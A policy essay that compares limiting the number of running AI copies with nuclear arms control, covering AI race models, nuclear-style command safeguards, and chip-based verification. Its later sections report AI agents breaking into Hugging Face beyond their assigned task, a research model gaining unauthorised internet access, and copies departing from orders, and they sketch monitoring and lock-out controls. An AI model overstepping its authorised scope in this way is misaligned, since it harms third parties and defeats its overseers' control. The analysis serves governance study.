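A government may want copies even if they lose money. A defence ministry might pay for copies that design weapons or look for flaws in a rival's networks, just as it pays for warheads. How many it wants depends on the job. Once copies have found most of the exploitable flaws in a program, further copies will find very little. Weapons research has no such obvious end, though it may have to wait for laboratories and factories that extra copies cannot speed up.

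Fear of a rival can push the number of copies higher still, through the security dilemma. Military planners who think a rival runs between one and three million copies will probably plan for three million, and the rival will respond in kind. If Shulman and Armstrong are right that a small lead could become decisive, this fear would be much stronger, because a state that fell slightly behind could not count on catching up.

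A state that runs copies only to make money might still alarm its neighbours, because a data centre full of copies doing accounts and customer service is also a potential military reserve. Nuclear weapons are different, because no civilian industry keeps thousands of warheads that a government could call up in a crisis.

### Did nuclear arsenals limit themselves?

Nuclear arsenals seem to have a natural limit. Once a state can destroy its enemy even after suffering a first strike, extra warheads add little to the threat. Pentagon analysts in the 1960s estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching their targets would kill about 30% of the Soviet population and destroy about three quarters of Soviet industry. Doubling that to 800 would have raised deaths to about 39% and destroyed almost no more industry.

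If this ceiling had limited what states built, the superpowers would have stopped at a thousand or two warheads, allowing for losses and failures. Instead, the American stockpile reached about 31,000 in 1967. The Soviet Union had about 8,000 warheads that year, and by the end of the decade few people in Washington doubted that it could retaliate. The Soviet Union still went on to build about 40,000. The world total peaked at more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s, about twenty years after retaliation had become nearly certain on both sides.

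The United States and the Soviet Union built so many warheads partly because their planners wanted to do more than retaliate. They aimed many warheads at the other side's missiles and airfields, so each new silo on one side gave the other side another target. Both armies also wanted nuclear shells and short-range missiles for the battlefield. The number of warheads that seemed sufficient therefore rose with the rival's arsenal, and the number of AI copies that seems sufficient might rise with a rival's in the same way.

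The claim fits other countries better. According to the Federation of American Scientists, quoted in The Washington Times (2026), the United States and Russia hold about 86% of the world's warheads, and no other nuclear power sees a need for more than a few hundred. Britain and France have kept arsenals of that size for decades, even though Russia's is many times larger. They may have accepted this partly because they are American allies and partly because warheads are expensive. China also kept a small arsenal for decades, but has been expanding it quickly since about 2020.

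The world total has since fallen by more than 80%. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) put it at about 12,187 warheads, of which 9,745 are in military stockpiles and the rest await dismantlement. These are estimates because governments keep the exact numbers secret. Our World in Data (2026) warns that the totals are a crude measure of danger because warheads vary greatly in destructive power.

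Nuclear arsenals shrank for several reasons. The American military began retiring old air-defence and battlefield weapons in the late 1960s, well before any treaty required cuts, which is the best evidence that a country can limit its own arsenal. But the largest reductions came after 1987. That year the superpowers agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles, and in 1991 they agreed to cut their long-range ones. Washington and Moscow also withdrew thousands of short-range weapons under informal initiatives in 1991 and 1992. The Soviet collapse removed most of the reason for the competition and much of Moscow's money for it. Assured retaliation probably made deep cuts seem safe, but it did not cause them, since it had existed long before.

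The decline in nuclear warheads may be ending. L'Orient Today's *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* reports that the total fell by 144 over the past year while the number available for use rose by 141. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says the total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads, and it expects new warheads to soon outnumber those being dismantled.

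There is less of a natural limit on the number of useful copies than on the number of useful warheads. A state has little use for more warheads once it has enough to destroy its rival's cities, but it can nearly always use more copies for research. However, nuclear retaliation might still protect a state that had fewer copies than its rival. Leaders who were confident of that could tolerate being behind in copies, as Britain and France tolerate being behind in warheads.

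### A model of the race to build AI

Shulman and Armstrong sketched a formal model of an AI race in 2011. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked it out in full. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability, a random number between zero and a maximum called µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

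score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds the first system. That team's safety level is its probability of avoiding a disaster, so a winner with safety 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. The losers' precautions make no difference. The higher µ is, the more the race depends on skill, and the harder it is for a team to make up for a lack of skill by taking risks.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model assumes that teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

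Suppose two teams have enmity 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. *Racing to the Precipice* describes this as close to the real position of AI researchers, who know their resources but not how hard the problem is. Both teams start with safety at 0.8. If one cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, because it would succeed with that probability, so it gains 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team makes the cut. The other team reasons in the same way, and both keep cutting until safety reaches 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005. The risk of disaster is then 50%. With n teams and enmity e, safety is µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

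If each team knows only its own capability, a stronger team can afford to be safer. In this two-team case, each sets its safety at half its capability. If both teams know everything, the leader's safety depends on its lead. At enmity 1, the runner-up would drop every precaution to win, so the leader can keep only as much safety as its lead allows. Suppose the two capabilities happen to be 0.8 and 0.6:

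| What the teams know | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster in this race | Average risk over all possible capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Only their own | 0.4 | 60% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 0.2 | 80% | 67% |

The same formulas give the average risk for other numbers of teams, levels of enmity and values of µ:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
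|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk, as does a higher µ. More teams usually increase it, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. At enmity 0.5 and µ = 4, for example, the risk is about 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

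Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information can make the race more dangerous. The risk is never lower than when teams know nothing about capabilities. Whether the risk is higher when they know everyone's capability or only their own depends on enmity and µ. The result is awkward for arms control, which usually involves rivals showing each other what they have. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams might agree to abandon the equilibrium, and acknowledge that secrecy would make such an agreement harder to reach. Inspectors who confirmed that both sides were keeping their promises would provide a kind of information that the model doesn't include.

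Another assumption in the model is that precautions can only slow a team down. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that they can help a company compete by attracting good staff and sometimes customers. He says that rivals have copied some of Anthropic's practices after job candidates who turned them down explained why. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he is hardly a neutral judge, but if he is right, precautions lower a team's score less than they do in the model.

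### From building a system to running copies

The race model ends when the first team builds its system, so it does not predict how many copies the winner would then run. To do that, it would need at least two owners who already have the system, a cost for each copy, and a rule for how an owner's advantage depends on how many copies it and its rival run. It would also need to allow owners to change their numbers over time, and to specify whether more copies make an accident more likely.

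Two rival states could both gain from an agreement to limit copies, yet each would be tempted to break it. In a simple model, they compete for an advantage worth $100 billion a year and divide it in proportion to the copies they run. Each copy costs $2,500 a year. At equilibrium, each state runs ten million copies, spends $25 billion and gets half the advantage, for a net gain of $25 billion. If they agreed to run one million each, they would still split the advantage equally, but each would net $47.5 billion. A state that secretly ran five million while its rival kept to one million would net about $71 billion.

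Now suppose that each copy also does $3,000 worth of civilian work a year. Every copy then pays for itself even without its military advantage, so neither state has a reason to stop adding copies until it runs out of chips or of work at that price. A limit, which saved both states money in the first version, would now cost them money. Rivals who agree to limit warheads save money, as in the first version, so copies are harder to limit by treaty.

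### What a limit would cost

AI is a general-purpose technology, as many of the writers in Hatz's review point out, so a limit on copies could slow economic growth and medical research as well as weapons programmes. Cutting the number of warheads does not hold back hospitals or factories. In the example of the profit-seeking owner, a ceiling of 100,000 streams would prevent up to 900,000 others from doing work worth between 32 cents and $1 an hour each. Some of that work might be trivial, but some might be drug research.

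AI companies expect very large benefits from their technology. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly accelerate economic growth. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits AI with already speeding up scientific discovery and helping people find treatments. Amodei's company and OpenAI both sell AI, so they have reason to think well of it. Világgazdaság mentions a more modest example, a model called CellGemma from Google's parent company Alphabet that predicts how human cells will respond to possible treatments.

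The same system can also produce both military and civilian results. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic reported in October that its model Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits for tasks that included chemistry. At the end of November it reported that unreleased models had helped to develop an algorithm related to the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The first result would interest chemists and the second would interest intelligence services, so a government that capped the number of copies would get fewer results of both kinds.

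Supporters of controls can reply that a limit could apply to particular uses rather than to every copy. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes a waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose. For 60 to 90 days, a company with a much more capable new model could not use it to build the next one, except for safety work. The waiting period would not stop a hospital from using the model. The Chemical Weapons Convention draws a similar line between uses.

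A limit could also apply only above a certain scale. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers build AI systems above a specified level of capability. Amodei would rather use capability thresholds than cap computing power. He would block models that cross a threshold without matching improvements in safety, and he would apply the rules only to the leading companies, but he gives no values for the thresholds. OpenAI also proposes thresholds, with safeguards required before a system crosses each one.

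These proposals address much of the objection because they would leave most existing uses of AI alone. But they limit only what a model can do, so a state could still run any number of copies of a permitted model. To spare civilian work, a limit on copies might cap how many could work together on one military or research project while allowing any number to serve separate customers. This exemption would make the limit harder to inspect, because the same chips can do either kind of work and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

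### Restraint in 2026

AI companies showed some restraint in 2026, mostly after their own systems frightened them. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach led OpenAI to pause its model training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to strengthen its defences.

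At the end of that month, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes nearly all the signatories as wanting better chatbots, doctors and science, but not superintelligence in 2027. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists critics' complaints that the signatories were naive about China, wanted rules to protect their own companies, and were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

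The last complaint doesn't account for the prisoner's dilemma in Axios's headline, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither raced. An employee can believe that every company should slow down and that it would be pointless for one to do so alone. Not everyone accepts that the companies are sincere. In June, after Anthropic had suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI and cited the treaty on medium-range missiles as a loose model, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

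In late September, CBS News quoted President Trump as saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press reported his promise never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

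Under the accord, each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. It should also hire an outside auditor and appoint an independent board committee to oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set up a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The accord also creates no new legal requirements, though *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is supposed to be "morally binding". None of these provisions limits how fast a company develops its models or how many copies it runs.

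The companies went somewhat further on their own. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of its research models got unauthorised access to the internet. The same month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Neither measure lasted long. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October, and Mowshowitz's *AI #196* shows that OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November.

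On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although no incident had forced it to. The company also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new leading model to improve later ones. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which will make up for part of the delay.

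Both companies think voluntary restraint is too weak. OpenAI wrote that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether its rivals kept comparable standards. Amodei wants the rules in law, because one company that ignored them could endanger everyone. The race model predicts roughly this. A team that adds to its safety lowers its score, and it can do so without falling behind only if it has a lead or expects the others to do the same.

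Slowing down may shrink the American lead over China less than many people fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work through distillation and other means. If American companies held back new models, Chinese developers would have less to learn from. The article also argues that each step up in capability multiplies the compute needed, so an American company that gave up a large share of its compute would lose less ground than one might expect. This second point doesn't apply to the number of copies, because a company that gives up half its chips can run only about half as many.

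A pause in training can even increase the number of copies. Világgazdaság argues that Anthropic's delay may please its shareholders because the company can focus on earning money from its existing models. Chips that would have trained the next model can run more copies of the current one for paying customers. OpenAI's stricter pause in September also covered internal use of its leading models, so for 11 days the company ran fewer copies for its own research.

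## Who would command the copies?

However many copies an owner runs, someone has to give them orders. Nuclear-armed states have faced a similar problem for decades. They want their weapons to work whenever the right person gives the order and never otherwise, but the locks and checks that prevent accidental or unauthorized use can also hinder authorized use.

### How nuclear command works

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service says the president may ask for advice but doesn't need anyone's agreement, and that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. A military aide carrying a case of prepared war plans is always near the president. The president uses codes from a card to prove their identity to officers at the Pentagon, then gives the order, and the military command for nuclear forces carries it out.

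This arrangement keeps generals from starting a nuclear war on their own, but it gives little protection against a reckless president. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, but doubts about an order's legality are more likely to lead to discussion and a changed order than to a refusal. Cold War planners wanted speed because a missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine in perhaps half that time. The president might have less than ten minutes to decide. Some members of Congress think that when the country is not under attack, the president could take the time to consult them first. India already requires a political council, chaired by the prime minister, to authorise nuclear use collectively.

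Further down the chain of command, the military relies on the two-person rule. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires at least two screened people present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile crew, two officers check the launch order against a sealed code and then turn two keys at the same moment, in keyholes too far apart for one person to reach both.

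The rule guards against a single officer who is careless, disturbed or disloyal. It would not stop two officers who conspired, so the department also investigates people's backgrounds, assesses their health and interviews them before they start, and re-evaluates them periodically.

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), for all American nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would fire them. Bellovin (2004) lists enemy countries, terrorists and rogue American troops among those the locks should stop, but says the original concern was allies. Some newer locks also disable the weapon if someone tampers with it. Still, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) says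 only that such measures "prevent or delay" unauthorised use, so guards would have to recover a stolen weapon before the thieves got past the lock.

### Starting, instructing and stopping copies

The United States has used nuclear weapons in war twice, while an AI company may start and stop copies thousands of times a day. No president or chief executive could approve every start. They could instead approve blocks of work, such as up to 50,000 copies for vaccine research over three months, and software could prevent any beyond that limit from starting. Some nuclear safeguards could be adapted for AI, though each adaptation would have a weakness that the original doesn't.

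| Nuclear safeguard | What it guards against | Possible AI counterpart | Weakness of the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential authorisation | Officers who act on their own | A named official approves each large block of work | The official cannot follow what every copy does |
| Two-person rule | One careless or disloyal person | Two people approve any change to the copies' instructions | Someone may hide a change in the training |
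| Permissive action link | Thieves, allies, rogue crews | Encrypted weights that need a key to run | A decrypted copy has no lock |

A thief has to defeat the lock on each stolen warhead separately, but once they have one decrypted file of an AI system's weights, encryption no longer protects any copy. A lock built into the chips that run the system would still work after such a leak, once enough chips had one.

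Instructing copies of an AI system is also more complicated than choosing a target from a war plan. A developer shapes the model's general behaviour in training, an operator adds standing instructions that apply to every copy, and users set particular tasks. Someone who controlled the training or the standing instructions could change every copy's behaviour at once, perhaps by making them secretly favour one person, and users might never notice. A two-person rule would guard against this fairly well, especially if the system kept a record of changes that neither person could delete.

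Copies of an AI system are easier to stop than ballistic missiles, which nobody can recall after launch. An owner can shut down the copies within seconds and restart them from a stored copy if the shutdown was a mistake. It would therefore make sense to require several people to agree before a large number of copies is started, but to let any one of those people stop them. A military commander might object that an enemy could then disable the whole force by bribing a single official.

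### Companies, governments and an international authority

Companies hold the most capable models today. Their staff understand the systems, and as long as several companies compete, no single executive commands all the best copies. Governments can also restrain companies, as the Commerce Department did when it cut off access to Anthropic's models in June. But nobody elected the executives, and a handful of employees may control the instructions for millions of copies. Companies also have to sell access, which gives them a reason to run more copies and makes the weights harder to guard.

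An elected government has a better claim than a company to make decisions about war and public safety, and it does not need to sell access. If no one else in the country held copies, fewer people could use the system recklessly. However, the same leader would then command the army, the police and the copies, and secrecy rules might hide the copies' work from the public. Rival governments would probably also find a military programme more alarming than a company that sells chatbots.

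A government can share command of the copies without owning the system. It could station officials at the company and require their approval for large blocks of work, while the company's engineers kept control of the computers. Neither side could then easily direct a large force of copies alone. This division might fail in an emergency, when officials could order the engineers to comply.

An international authority would keep any one state from using the copies against the others, which was part of the appeal of international ownership under the Baruch Plan. But an authority with many members might decide slowly, or let one member block every decision. If only the most advanced states ran it, critics would object that it widened the gap between those states and everyone else, an objection Hatz also finds in discussions of the nuclear regime. And if the authority held the only powerful copies,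 nobody outside it could resist a group that captured it.

In a more modest version, national governments would run their own copies, but a technical lock would stop them from exceeding a certain number without the authority's approval. A government that had kept an unlocked copy of the weights could get around this, so the arrangement would work only if the lock were in the chips or the authority could find out what the chips were doing.

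### Rule without soldiers and officials

Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB joined a coup against President Gorbachev. Officers refused to send their men to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. A few people who commanded many obedient copies would need less cooperation from others.

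Surveillance is an obvious use for the copies. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff to watch 16 million people. The larger owner in the earlier worked example could run 625,000 streams. Nobody knows how many streams it would take to replace one secret policeman, but copies could read private letters without tiring, and an obedient copy would never warn a friend or leak a file to the press, as a human officer might.

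Copies on a server can't arrest anyone, so a would-be dictator would still need police and soldiers unless robots could replace them. Technicians would also have to keep the data centres running, and they could refuse. The danger would appear sooner in office work, where a leader who wanted to falsify accounts or draw up lists of opponents could give the job to copies instead of officials who might object.

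This danger exists with any of the three holders, since a company's chief executive could misuse obedient copies just as a president could. Dividing the authority to start, instruct and stop copies among people who don't answer to one another would make misuse harder. Letting courts or a legislature read the records of what the copies did would also help.

Developers could also train the copies to refuse illegal orders, as a good officer should. Human discretion has been valuable in nuclear command. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. Giving copies similar discretion could help protect against a tyrant, but a commander could not be sure that they would obey in a real emergency. The people who trained them would also decide which orders the copies treated as illegal,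 and those might be the people the refusals should guard against.

### Copies that depart from their orders

A warhead may explode by accident, but it can't misunderstand an order or find an unexpected way to carry one out. The Department of Defense requires that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion be at most one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and at most one in a million in an event such as a plane crash. Engineers can aim for such figures because they can test how the physical parts fail.

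Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for how often an AI system would depart from its orders, and even once in a million tasks would be too often. If 625,000 streams each did 100 tasks a day, that rate would mean about 62 departures a day. Most would probably be harmless, but one could be an attack on another country's computers.

A correct code shows only that the right person gave the order. The system may still carry it out by means that person would have forbidden, or it may pursue a goal that emerged in training, the possibility Bengio raised. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, AI agents went beyond their assigned task.

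Some features of warhead design could still be useful. Modern American warheads contain switches called stronglinks, which block the electricity needed for detonation. One of them lets it through only after a human enters a particular signal, which the weapon must not store. By the same principle, an AI system should have no access to the keys for starting more copies or approving dangerous actions. Another part, the weaklink, fails early in a fire, which disables the weapon before the stronglink fails. An AI system could similarly lose its permissions whenever the software monitoring it stopped working.

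The two-person rule is weaker if the second "person" is another copy. Two officers are unlikely to have the same fault on the same day, but two copies of one model have identical weights and may make the same mistake or pursue the same unwanted goal. A different model would be a better check. Human supervisors would be even more independent, but they could read only a tiny part of what hundreds of thousands of streams produced.

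Disobedient copies could also start a conflict between states. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes a proposal by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution that, in both the US and China, only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. If an AI system malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or fell under someone else's control, it might launch such an attack. The country under attack could then have only minutes to work out whether its rival's government had ordered it.

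### Would a state share its locks with a rival?

A state has reason to want its enemy's weapons under firm control, because an accidental or unauthorised launch could hit it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union on permissive action links for this reason, and suggests that Washington may want to make Chinese AI safer too.

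The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) studied cases in which the United States helped, or failed to help, the Soviet Union, Russia and China with nuclear safety. As Hatz summarises the study, the outcome depended mainly on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. Helping with complex safety technology required experts from both countries to work closely together. Each side then risked exposing sensitive information, so a high degree of trust was needed.

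An American official could recommend coded locks to a Soviet one without giving much away, but helping to fit a modern lock inside a Soviet warhead would have meant learning how that warhead worked, and probably revealing something about American warheads. The side receiving help may also suspect sabotage. Pakistani officials reportedly feared that American locks would contain a secret switch for disabling Pakistan's weapons.

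Ding considers what his findings mean for "permissive action links for AI", technical locks that would keep unauthorised people from using a system. His argument implies that rivals could fairly easily share simple practices, such as requiring two people to approve any change to the copies' instructions. A lock built into chips or wrapped around a model's weights would be much harder to share, because experts would need to understand how the other side trains and runs its models. The United States and China have little of the trust this would require.

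Helping a rival with AI safety may make its system more powerful. A permissive action link doesn't increase a bomb's explosive force, but a method that makes copies follow orders more reliably also makes them more useful to an army. RAND therefore suggests that discussing how each side manages risks and reports incidents may be safer than technical cooperation. It also argues that experts should start meeting early, because an existing relationship made the nuclear cooperation easier. Such talks seem realistic, but each government would still build its own controls and decide whether to use them.

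### What the American and Chinese leaders have promised

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the principle in their published accounts of the meeting, but it is not a treaty and nobody checks compliance. The promise was probably easy to make, because neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision.

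An AI system might identify an incoming attack, recommend a response and rank the targets, and a human might then approve the result in a few minutes. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that governments still need to work out what human oversight means for each function connected with nuclear weapons.

Two years later the promise seemed to widen. On 20 November 2026, the day after President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decisions made by AI. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* gives another version from the same interview,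 that no major military operation should start without a human involved.

Of these versions, a rule about any military decision would cover a single drone choosing a target, while a rule about major operations might allow the drone to choose once a general had approved the campaign. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, so there is no official wording to settle which version is right. The three-way declaration that Trump, Xi and President Putin issued at Shenzhen does repeat a much older formula, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

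Bessent is well placed to know what the leaders discussed, since Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes him as the lead American official on relations with China. But the Chinese account is vaguer. According to Rediff (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. That proposal is about AI in general and doesn't mention military operations.

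"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. A tired officer who approved every recommendation would still be involved. Jiang wants the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they can't use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. They may find this hard, because the United States accepts "human control" for nuclear decisions but prefers the looser "human judgement" for the use of conventional weapons (SIPRI, 2026).

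Neither promise limits how many copies a state may run or who may start and stop them. Copies that design weapons or speed up AI research make no military decisions, so neither promise covers them. Nor does either promise cover copies that a government uses to watch its own citizens. The promises also don't specify which humans must be involved, or how many, so a state could keep both while one person commanded all its copies.

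## Could inspectors verify a limit on copies?

The United States and China have made promises about human control, but without a way to check them. A limit on running copies would need one, because a state that obeyed the limit while its rival cheated could fall behind without knowing. Inspectors could probably count most of the chips in known data centres using existing methods. Learning what the chips were doing without also learning secrets would be much harder, and inspectors could never show that nobody had kept a stored copy.

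### Why states keep inspectors out

Arms control would save rivals money, yet they rarely agree to it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse because inspectors learn more than they need to check compliance. Someone who visits a military base to look for banned missiles also sees how the base is laid out and defended, which would help in planning an attack on it. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors look wherever they liked.

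An agreement can work only if inspectors have a good enough chance of catching cheating to deter it, but do not learn so much that their own government would gain more by breaking the agreement and exploiting what they found. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions, so two states that would gain from a limit keep arming.

Coe and Vaynman's model has one state that may arm in secret and another that watches it. To illustrate deterrence with made-up numbers, suppose an attempt to arm costs 1, has a 20% chance of success, and brings a gain of 25 if it succeeds. The expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 25 − 1 = 4. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 10 to the cheat, and that it ends if the attempt succeeds (because new weapons soon become obvious) or if the other side detects a failed attempt. With no monitoring, the expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so cheating is worthwhile.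 A 25% chance of detecting a failed attempt adds 0.8 × 0.25 × 10 = 2 to the loss, and cheating is no longer worthwhile. If satellites and spies can provide that 25% chance, the agreement needs no inspectors. Otherwise the state that might arm has to let inspectors in, and it will do so only if it can tolerate what they might learn.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three arms competitions that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. He may also have wanted Iran to think he still had banned weapons, so fear of spies was probably not his only reason. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits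 without inspections. The naval powers did limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. During the Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

Rivals sometimes accept inspectors. Vaynman argues in a separate book that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can lead adversaries who expect deception to take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive checks.

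Letting inspectors in is riskier for AI than for nuclear weapons in one respect. A New START inspector could not remove a warhead, but an inspector with access to the computers that hold a model's weights might be able to copy them, and the copy would work as well as the original. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that even records of chip use might reveal how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which data centres do national security work.

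### Missiles, chemicals and AI compared

Some technologies are easier to inspect than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) covers 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Vaynman and Volpe asked how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, because that determines how much inspection an agreement needs. They also asked how deeply armed forces and industries have built each technology into their work, because inspectors of a widely used technology may learn secrets unrelated to the agreement.

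| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely do people use it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles, since about 1970 | Yes | For a few tasks | Several treaties |
| Nuclear material | Only with inspectors | For a few tasks | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Chemicals | Only with inspectors | Rarely in armies, everywhere in industry | Treaty with inspections that protect trade secrets |
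| Biotechnology, since the 1950s | Hardly | Very widely | Treaty without inspectors |
| AI | Probably not | Widely, and increasingly so | Vaynman and Volpe expect controls to fail |

A nuclear warhead has no civilian use, so an inspector who finds one doesn't need to determine its purpose. Uranium enrichment plants are harder to judge because the same plant can supply a power station or a bomb programme, so inspectors have to go inside. States allow this because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and inspecting them reveals little about it.

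A technology can become easier to monitor over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, largely because Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles, and the United States wanted to inspect them all. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. American intelligence could easily tell them apart, so the United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

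Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Nearly every attempt to limit one has failed, and the exception, the ban on biological weapons, has no inspectors. They expect AI to fall in the dead zone because a system's purpose may be visible only in its inner workings, which states will be reluctant to show to anyone. They suggest limiting how states use AI rather than what they possess, but acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

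Their forecast is less discouraging for a limit on copies than for a limit on military AI. Their study covered 24 technologies, but not AI, and it left out components such as microprocessors. An inspector enforcing a ceiling on all running copies wouldn't need to tell military copies from civilian ones, and could roughly estimate the total by counting chips. If civilian work were exempt, inspectors would have to find out what each copy was for.

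### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Such data centres may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites, but the chips come from only a few factories.

Monitors at those factories would record every chip, and sellers would report who bought it. Each buyer would then declare where it kept its chips. Inspectors would visit the declared data centres, compare the chips with the list, and install cameras to make sure no chips were removed. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start this work immediately if governments gave them access, since it requires no new technology.

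Chips might one day report their own location. A server at a known place would send the chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply would prove the chip was nearby. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Scher and Thiergart therefore think this method will probably need chips that resist tampering better than existing ones.

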